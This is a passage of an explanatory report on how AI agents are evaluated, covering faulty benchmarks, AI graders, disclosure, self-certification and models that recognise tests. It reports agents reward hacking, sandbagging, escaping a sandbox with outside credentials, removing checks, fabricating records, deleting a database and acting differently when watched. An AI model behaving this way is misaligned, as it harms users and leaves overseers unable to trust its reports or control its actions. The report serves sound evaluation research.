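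More computing usually helps as well, so a limit on it can lower a score. In 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It tells evaluators to report how much reasoning effort they allowed. It also warns that the same model may perform materially differently when rented from different companies, for instance because one of them has compressed it.

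The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. An assessor who wants to know the worst that a model could do should give it good tools, a generous budget and carefully tuned instructions, since a weak setup could hide a dangerous ability. A buyer wants to know how the product will perform with the settings and budget it will actually have. In either case, tuning the setup on the tasks used for the final score inflates that score. The International Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test, though the proportions matter less when there are plenty of tasks.

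### What a pass is supposed to mean

A perfectly repeatable score can still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a valid agent test. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

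τ-bench violated task validity in a way that would also matter for a returns agent. In 38 per cent of its airline tasks the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The grader looked only at whether the database had changed. An agent that returned nothing at all therefore passed every one of those tasks, and its 38 per cent beat an agent running on GPT-4o. If a fifth of the vendor's 400 complaints called for refusing a refund, an agent that never did anything would score 20 per cent.

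Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Its items cover, for example, whether the agent can access the answers, whether someone has shown that each task is solvable, and whether an agent could pass by guessing. The researchers then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

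Most of the measured errors made the agents look better than they were. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it tried too few kinds of input. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100 per cent without doing any of them. But OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, understated one agent's score in its web browser section by 28 points, because websites had changed since its makers wrote the tasks and 13 of the section's 46 problems no longer worked. A buyer therefore can't correct published scores by subtracting a few points from each.

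The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break into websites. Its grader was counting some attacks as successful merely because a certain command appeared in a log. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that fixing this and another fault reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

### SWE-bench Verified, from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified had most of these problems while it was the best-known test of programming agents. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code change that solved each one. The agent receives the report and the old code and has to write its own solution. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

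Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions, and some of its reports were too vague to act on. To try to fix this, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one independently. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported their scores on it whenever they released a new model.

The tests still passed some wrong solutions and failed some correct ones. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that agents had passed with wrong solutions on 5.2 per cent of the tasks, and that 24 per cent of the top 50 places in the public ranking were incorrect as a result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) focuses on correct solutions that failed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the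 models or the tasks were the cause. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, a solution to one task from pylint, a program that checks code, could pass only if it created a function called "get_annotation", although that name wasn't in the problem report. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't requested in the report, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

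The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best model already scored 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to show progress.

OpenAI also found contamination, which means that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have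 revealed them in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

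If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed some of the broken tasks. This is possible partly because some had tests too weak to catch incomplete work. OpenAI competes for high scores on such benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But here it was discrediting its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which it had made after an expensive review that seemed thorough in 2024.

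### Faults across many benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read the instructions, tests and reference answers, and reported major faults in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. The rate was 13 per cent in mathematics, 14 per cent in coding and 21 per cent in benchmarks of agents and tool use. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, 42 per cent. About half of the problems in safety and alignment benchmarks concerned grading, because it is harder to score whether an answer is safe than whether a sum is correct.

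The AI auditor makes mistakes as well. In a trial with an older Claude model, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had corrected without knowing its findings. Only 58 per cent of its findings exactly matched one of those corrections. Some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed, but some were false alarms, so 25.7 per cent is a rough estimate.

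Removing the faulty tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise alone does not prove that the tasks were faulty, because removing hard but fair tasks would also raise scores. The changes in ranking matter more to a buyer choosing between two products.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Their automated tool found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Many of the flaws let the agent access the answers or interfere with the grading program.

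The published scores on those nine benchmarks may still be accurate, because an agent may never try such shortcuts, but some agents do. Wang, Li and colleagues report that a model called IQuest-Coder-V1, with a claimed score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's recorded history. They also cite METR, which observed reward hacking by two leading models from 2025 in more than 30 per cent of evaluation runs. Many of the flaws can be fixed. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, automatic repairs reduced the share of tasks open to these shortcuts from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

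### From the test to real customers

A test with none of these faults may still measure something other than what its users care about. Construct validity is how well a test measures the intended concept, such as skill at handling returns. External validity is how well its results hold outside the test. The vendor's engineers probably wrote clear complaints about one problem at a time, whereas real customers send blurred photographs, mention two orders at once and sometimes lie. τ-bench has a similar weakness because a language model plays the customer.

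A pass rate also counts all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it. On a benchmark, each of these would count the same as a badly formatted answer. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would otherwise look excellent.

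The International Network warns that evaluators tend to test what a machine can easily score. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute to test the whole system in a realistic environment, and to measure both the result and how the system reached it. The furniture retailer's trial on 200 of its own old complaints comes closer to this than the vendor's benchmark does. However, the staff who handled those complaints may have made mistakes, which would then count as correct answers in the trial.

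### AI models as graders

A program can compare a refund with the correct sum, but it can't easily tell whether the agent explained a refusal clearly and politely. People can, but they are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as the grader. Anthropic describes such graders as flexible and able to handle open-ended work, but less consistent than programs and in need of regular comparison with human judgement. Programs can also reject good solutions that the test didn't anticipate. On one airline problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure.

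How well AI graders agree with people depends on the kind of work, so evidence from one field does not carry over to another. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the judgements of engineers and AI agents about what was wrong with a task overlapped in 74 per cent of cases, and the engineers were more likely to call a task broken. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used a language model as a grader whose accuracy had not been checked first. Zhu and colleagues found that this grader accepted empty replies as correct on some tasks.

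A single agreement rate can also mislead. If 90 per cent of an agent's work is good, a grader that passes everything will agree with a careful human 90 per cent of the time. An evaluator needs to know what share of good work the grader accepts (its sensitivity) and what share of bad work it rejects (its specificity). To measure both, people have to grade a sample of the same work.

Once these rates are known, there is a simple correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. Suppose a grader passes 80 per cent of an agent's attempts, accepts 95 per cent of good work and rejects 60 per cent of bad work. The passes consist of 95 per cent of the good attempts and 40 per cent of the bad ones. If *θ* is the true share of good attempts, then:

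$$0.80=0.95\,\theta+0.40\,(1-\theta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{0.80+0.60-1}{0.95+0.60-1}\approx 0.73$$

Out of 1,000 attempts, about 727 are good and 273 are bad. The grader passes 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, or 800 in total, so the measured success rate is 80 per cent when the true rate is about 73 per cent. The same grader would understate the success rate of an agent whose true rate is above about 89 per cent, because its wrong rejections would outnumber its wrong acceptances.

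The correction makes the score less precise, because the two error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the 80 per cent came from 400 attempts, and people had graded 100 good and 100 bad examples to measure the grader's errors. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 62 to 84 per cent for the true rate. An evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would have reported 76 to 84 per cent. The correction fails for a grader that does no better than chance, because its denominator is then zero. It also treats the human grades as correct, although people disagree too.

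Comparisons between agents can also be skewed because a model may grade work from its own family more leniently, a tendency known as self-preference. Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 73 per cent, but the grader rejects only 40 per cent of the bad work from the agent that shares its underlying model. That agent will score 85 per cent and the other 80. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on the unrelated agent doubles the gap, giving the favoured agent 83 per cent and the other 73. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to share one set of error rates between models without justification. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

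Using a grader from another company reduces this risk but may not remove it. The correlations Anthropic found show that leading models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a grader may mark an agent's mistake as correct because it would have made the same one. For the same reason, adding more graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three graders are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent of the time when they always make the same errors. Giving the grader a reference answer or a detailed marking guide should help, because it then relies less on its own knowledge.

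### What a report has to disclose

Published scores seldom come with enough information to check whether the tests are reliable or valid. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with more than 100,000 results. For 96.5 per cent of the results, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the wording of the instructions. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had provided 16.6 per cent of these details and the developers none. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that were not in the databases used for the study.

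For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. The researchers propose a standard record, the Evaluation Card, that links each score to the exact part of the benchmark, the scoring rule, the settings and the organisation that reported it. Software fills in much of the card from existing sources, because earlier schemes that relied on people to fill in forms were not widely adopted.

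According to the International Network's guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of what the model and any AI grader did, and report the uncertainty in their results and any signs that the model recognised the test. The guidance is only a partial standard for agents because it does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. It refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues and to Zhu and colleagues for advice on agents.

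Taken together, these recommendations would require the returns vendor to publish much more than "93 per cent":

| What the report should state | What a buyer can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the agent, underlying model, tools and settings | Whether the score applies to the product on sale |
| Attempts and spending allowed per task | Whether the agent would do as well on the buyer's budget |
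| Number of tasks and runs, with a confidence interval | Whether a lead over a rival could be luck |
| Share of tasks the agent gets right every time | Whether its failures are scattered or confined to certain tasks |
| Who wrote the tasks, and whether they were public before the model's training | Whether the model may have seen the answers |
| How the grader works, and its two error rates against human judgement | Whether the score is likely to be too high or too low |
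| Scores of a person and of an agent that does nothing | How much skill the score represents |
| Known faults, signs of cheating and the most serious failures | What the average conceals |

Even a complete report on one test can't show which other scores the vendor chose not to publish. There are also good reasons to withhold some test material. Canada's AI safety institute, whose advice AISI also summarises, favours as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold tasks that could help someone build a weapon or that would lose their value once models had trained on them. The returns vendor could follow this advice by publishing its methods and 20 sample complaints while keeping the other 380 private. Buyers would then have to trust the vendor about the quality of those 380, unless an outsider had examined them or had set its own blind test.

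## Agents that recognise a test

An AI agent may behave differently during an assessment because, unlike a car in a crash test, it can recognise that it is being tested. Its instructions, the data it reads and the replies from its tools can all reveal the test. In the returns vendor's 400 invented complaints, the clues might be order numbers that run in sequence or customers who never make a spelling mistake.

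Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. The term means only that a model's answers, written reasoning or internal signals differ between the two, and doesn't imply consciousness. An agent that recognises a test may behave as it otherwise would, or it may become more or less careful. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score may lead to fewer safeguards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently, so a high rate of recognition doesn't by itself show that a model's results are misleading.

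### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

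In 2025, people were still better than AI models at telling tests from real use. In an earlier study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, two human reviewers scored 0.996 on records of agents at work, while the best model scored 0.95. On ordinary chats, the reviewers scored 0.81 and the best model 0.77. The models also guessed "test" too often, so an agent may sometimes mistake a real customer for an invented one.

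A model that can correctly say whether it is being tested when asked may never consider the question otherwise, so researchers also read the reasoning that models write as they work. Hsu and Arnesen did this for six models at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of comparable real tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

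Those figures may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier using internal signals could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. Anthropic also uses internal signals in its system cards. An investigator with tools for reading them reviews records of automated audits, and a judge model then scores how much awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43 per cent of the records reached Anthropic's threshold, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

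Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can recognise a test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What models do when they recognise one

Hsu and Arnesen tested whether programming agents respected warnings they met during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that an agent behaves well only while someone is testing it.

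The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's aim. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a trap. When the researchers then told the models only that this was a test, the results did not change significantly. Stating a correct or incorrect aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. As Infobae notes, the test and real cases were matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

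In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, behaved better when told it was being tested, the more worrying reaction. On a task designed to tempt it, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the experimenter added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured.

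Evidence of sandbagging is more anecdotal. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test along with a document implying that its knowledge would be removed if it scored well. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes a run in which the model deliberately wrote several wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably an ethics test and that it should answer correctly. Anthropic's risk report also considers cases where a person instructs a model to underperform. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that a model might also do so of its own accord, to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. These cases show that sandbagging is possible but give little indication of how common it is.

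### Why training may favour agents that aim at the grader

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a grader gives it a high score. A model that does whatever the grader accepts will score at least as well as one that does what the developer wants, and higher when the grader is wrong. This strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, also works across many different tasks, so training may well strengthen it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current models increasingly looks like an effort to score well.

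An ordinary test can't distinguish the two models, because they behave identically whenever developer and grader agree. To address this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the difference in their behaviour showed whose wishes they followed. The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might have recognised that as a test.

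The researchers first tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor:

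| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later snapshot depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers saw a similar trend across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

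Nobody released these snapshots, and a product that has been through safety training may behave better. Both copies of the earlier snapshot also broke fewer promises after reading the invented documents than the model had before, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent, so the differences between copies are more informative than the individual percentages. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training could teach a model what graders reward in particular situations without changing its tendency to aim at those rewards. Such a model would do well on an assessor's test for the same reason that it did well in training.

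### What a good result no longer proves

A buyer who reasons that an agent behaved well in a test and will therefore behave well in use assumes that it acts alike in both. Suppose the returns agent pays out wrongly on 5 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never on those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real customers for tests, then:

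$$\text{failures in the test}=0.20\times 5\%=1\%\qquad\text{failures in use}=0.90\times 5\%=4.5\%$$

Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 1 per cent more precisely.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 show why improvements are hard to interpret when a model can recognise a test. The company set more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain an agent). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. That suspicion could explain part of the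 improvement, but probably not all of it, because Opus 5.5 did nearly as well, at 3.3 per cent, while recognising tests less often.

At least one assessor, Apollo Research, has declined to draw a conclusion about a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of its tests as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

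Bad results are more reliable than good ones when an agent may have recognised the test, because an agent that misbehaves under test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The same reasoning applies to CheatBench, which measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 78 per cent for Grok and 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Test recognition is more likely to have lowered Claude's rate than to have caused Grok's high one. Even so, a failure rate under test may not match the rate in use, as OpenAI's six models showed. Li and colleagues also point out that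 a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Success in a test is also good evidence of an ability, even if the agent recognised the test, because an agent can't break into a computer by pretending to. But the assessor has to check how the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which is impressive but isn't the ability the test was meant to measure. Failure is much weaker evidence that an agent lacks an ability, because the agent may have been sandbagging.

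### The comparison with Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used signs such as the steering wheel hardly moving, as happens when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess in 2014 by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment.

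AI agents, like Volkswagen's cars, face predictable tests, and the remedy in both cases is to measure what they do outside the laboratory. But people wrote Volkswagen's software to deceive regulators. An agent can acquire a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, so an honest vendor may be as badly misled as its customers. Investigators could also look for the trigger in Volkswagen's code, whereas a language model contains no such rule for anyone to read.

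Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse, whereas Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner. Even a better result doesn't necessarily involve deceit. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's suspicion that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

### Ways to get better evidence

The obvious response is to make tests more realistic. Li and colleagues examined a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. OpenAI's researchers report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulated use reduced how often models thought they were being tested to about the rate in real use. It also predicted the new model's rate of misbehaviour better than the previous model's record did in eight of the 11 cases where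 the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half.

Agents are harder to simulate than chats because the tester has to invent their tools' replies. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation even when the conversation is real. It also warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replaying ordinary conversations will also miss situations too rare to appear in them.

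Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, according to the publication Transformer. Recognising tests therefore accounted for only part of its improvement. However, the method may have unintended effects. Some of the signals represented fake or suspicious content in general, and a less suspicious agent might also be easier for a fraudster to deceive.

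Monitoring agents in real use avoids the need for a test that imitates real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and with audits in which other AI agents search for failures. Those audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. But monitoring customers' use starts only after release, when failures can already do harm, and it catches only failures that the monitor can recognise. The monitor is also a kind of grader, and Anthropic's risk report, as Kumari describes it, acknowledges that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe.

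### Why some evaluators are less worried

Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Others who spoke to NPR were more positive. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal, which he called "really good news".

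Some measurements support them. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness of tests had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects", although its internal signals could largely distinguish tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Fable 5.2 may be an exception, but the evidence for that is one quick experiment.

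Mallen's point about motives doesn't rule out a model that games a test merely to score well. Such a model would still mislead a buyer, but it would be less dangerous than one hiding a long-term plan. OpenAI continues to use fixed tests to compare models and to catch deterioration between versions. This works best when the models recognise the tests about equally often, but each new generation seems to recognise them more.

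## Vendors that certify their own agents

Anyone who tests an AI agent has to allow for luck, faulty tasks and agents that recognise when they are being tested. When a vendor tests and certifies its own agent, buyers have another reason for doubt, because they see only the results the vendor chooses to show them.

Self-certification is a vendor's own statement that its product meets a published standard, with no outsider deciding whether it does. Internal testing is different, and every vendor needs it, if only to find faults before customers do. The returns vendor's engineers would have to run their 400 invented complaints even if an outside body made the final decision. A vendor that certifies itself may still pay an outside laboratory for some of the tests. The returns vendor's claim of 93 per cent isn't a certification, since no standard sets the score an agent needs, but shops have to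 take it on trust in much the same way.

### The case for letting vendors decide

The vendor can read the agent's instructions, its logs and past customers' complaints, and it knows which faults its engineers have struggled to fix. The outside evaluator in our example had two weeks to test the agent and could use only the customer interface. The vendor can also repeat its tests the same afternoon it updates the agent. If every update had to wait three weeks for an outsider's decision, shops would have to keep using an agent with known faults or switch to a version that nobody had certified. Even an outside assessor may be influenced by the vendor if the vendor chooses and pays it.

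Self-certification also makes it clear who is responsible. A vendor that signs a false declaration may face a fine or a claim for damages, and it can't blame a certifier. How far this deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. If a false claim brings in £200,000 and the penalty is £1 million, a vendor that cares only about money will lie unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. That chance may be low for faults that customers seldom report, such as refunds that are too large. A fine also does nothing to correct a vendor that believes its own inflated figures.

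### How selection inflates a score

A vendor can inflate its agent's score without inventing results by writing easy test complaints, allowing the agent several attempts at each, or choosing when to stop the test. An agent that handles 90 per cent of complaints correctly has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring 93 per cent or more on 400 complaints, but a 21 per cent chance on the first 100. A vendor that checks the score after 100 complaints and stops if it is high will therefore get an inflated score far more often than one that always completes all 400.

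Another way is to run the whole test several times and publish the best result. If each run uses *n* fresh complaints and the agent's true success rate is *p*, the best of *N* runs will average about:

$$p+c_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *c*<sub>N</sub> is the average of the highest of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. With a true rate of 90 per cent and 400 complaints, the square root is 1.5 percentage points.

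| Runs | *c*<sub>N</sub> | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 93.0% |

The vendor's 93 per cent could therefore be the highest of 27 results from an agent that is right only 90 per cent of the time. The usual confidence interval, 90.5 to 95.5 per cent, would then not include the true rate, because it is calculated as if the vendor had run only one test.

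Vendors more often compare different versions of an agent, and then part of the gain is real. Suppose engineers build ten versions whose true success rates vary around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and chance adds the same amount of variation to each test score. On average, the best score will be about 93.3 per cent, and the version that achieved it will have a true rate of about 91.6 per cent. Choosing that version is sensible, but the vendor shouldn't advertise the winning score, because one more test on fresh complaints would give an unbiased figure.

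### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models now called Arena. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to beat it about 64 per cent of the time. An outside organisation runs the ranking, not the vendors, but it let vendors choose which of their results to publish.

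*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at once and did not have to publish every score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

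They then tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company with many entries can exploit such noise. A single pair of copies doesn't show how large the advantage usually is, and the study's simulation doesn't settle this either, because the study gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed, and put the gain at about 11 points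 after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6 per cent of the time, but the lead could still move it up a few places when several models have nearly equal scores.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues said they did not learn that some providers were testing several versions until they contacted the organisers that November. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in it.

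Private tests also give a company users' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show an equal gain in Arena's ranking. The researchers noted that ArenaHard and Arena scores are highly correlated. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

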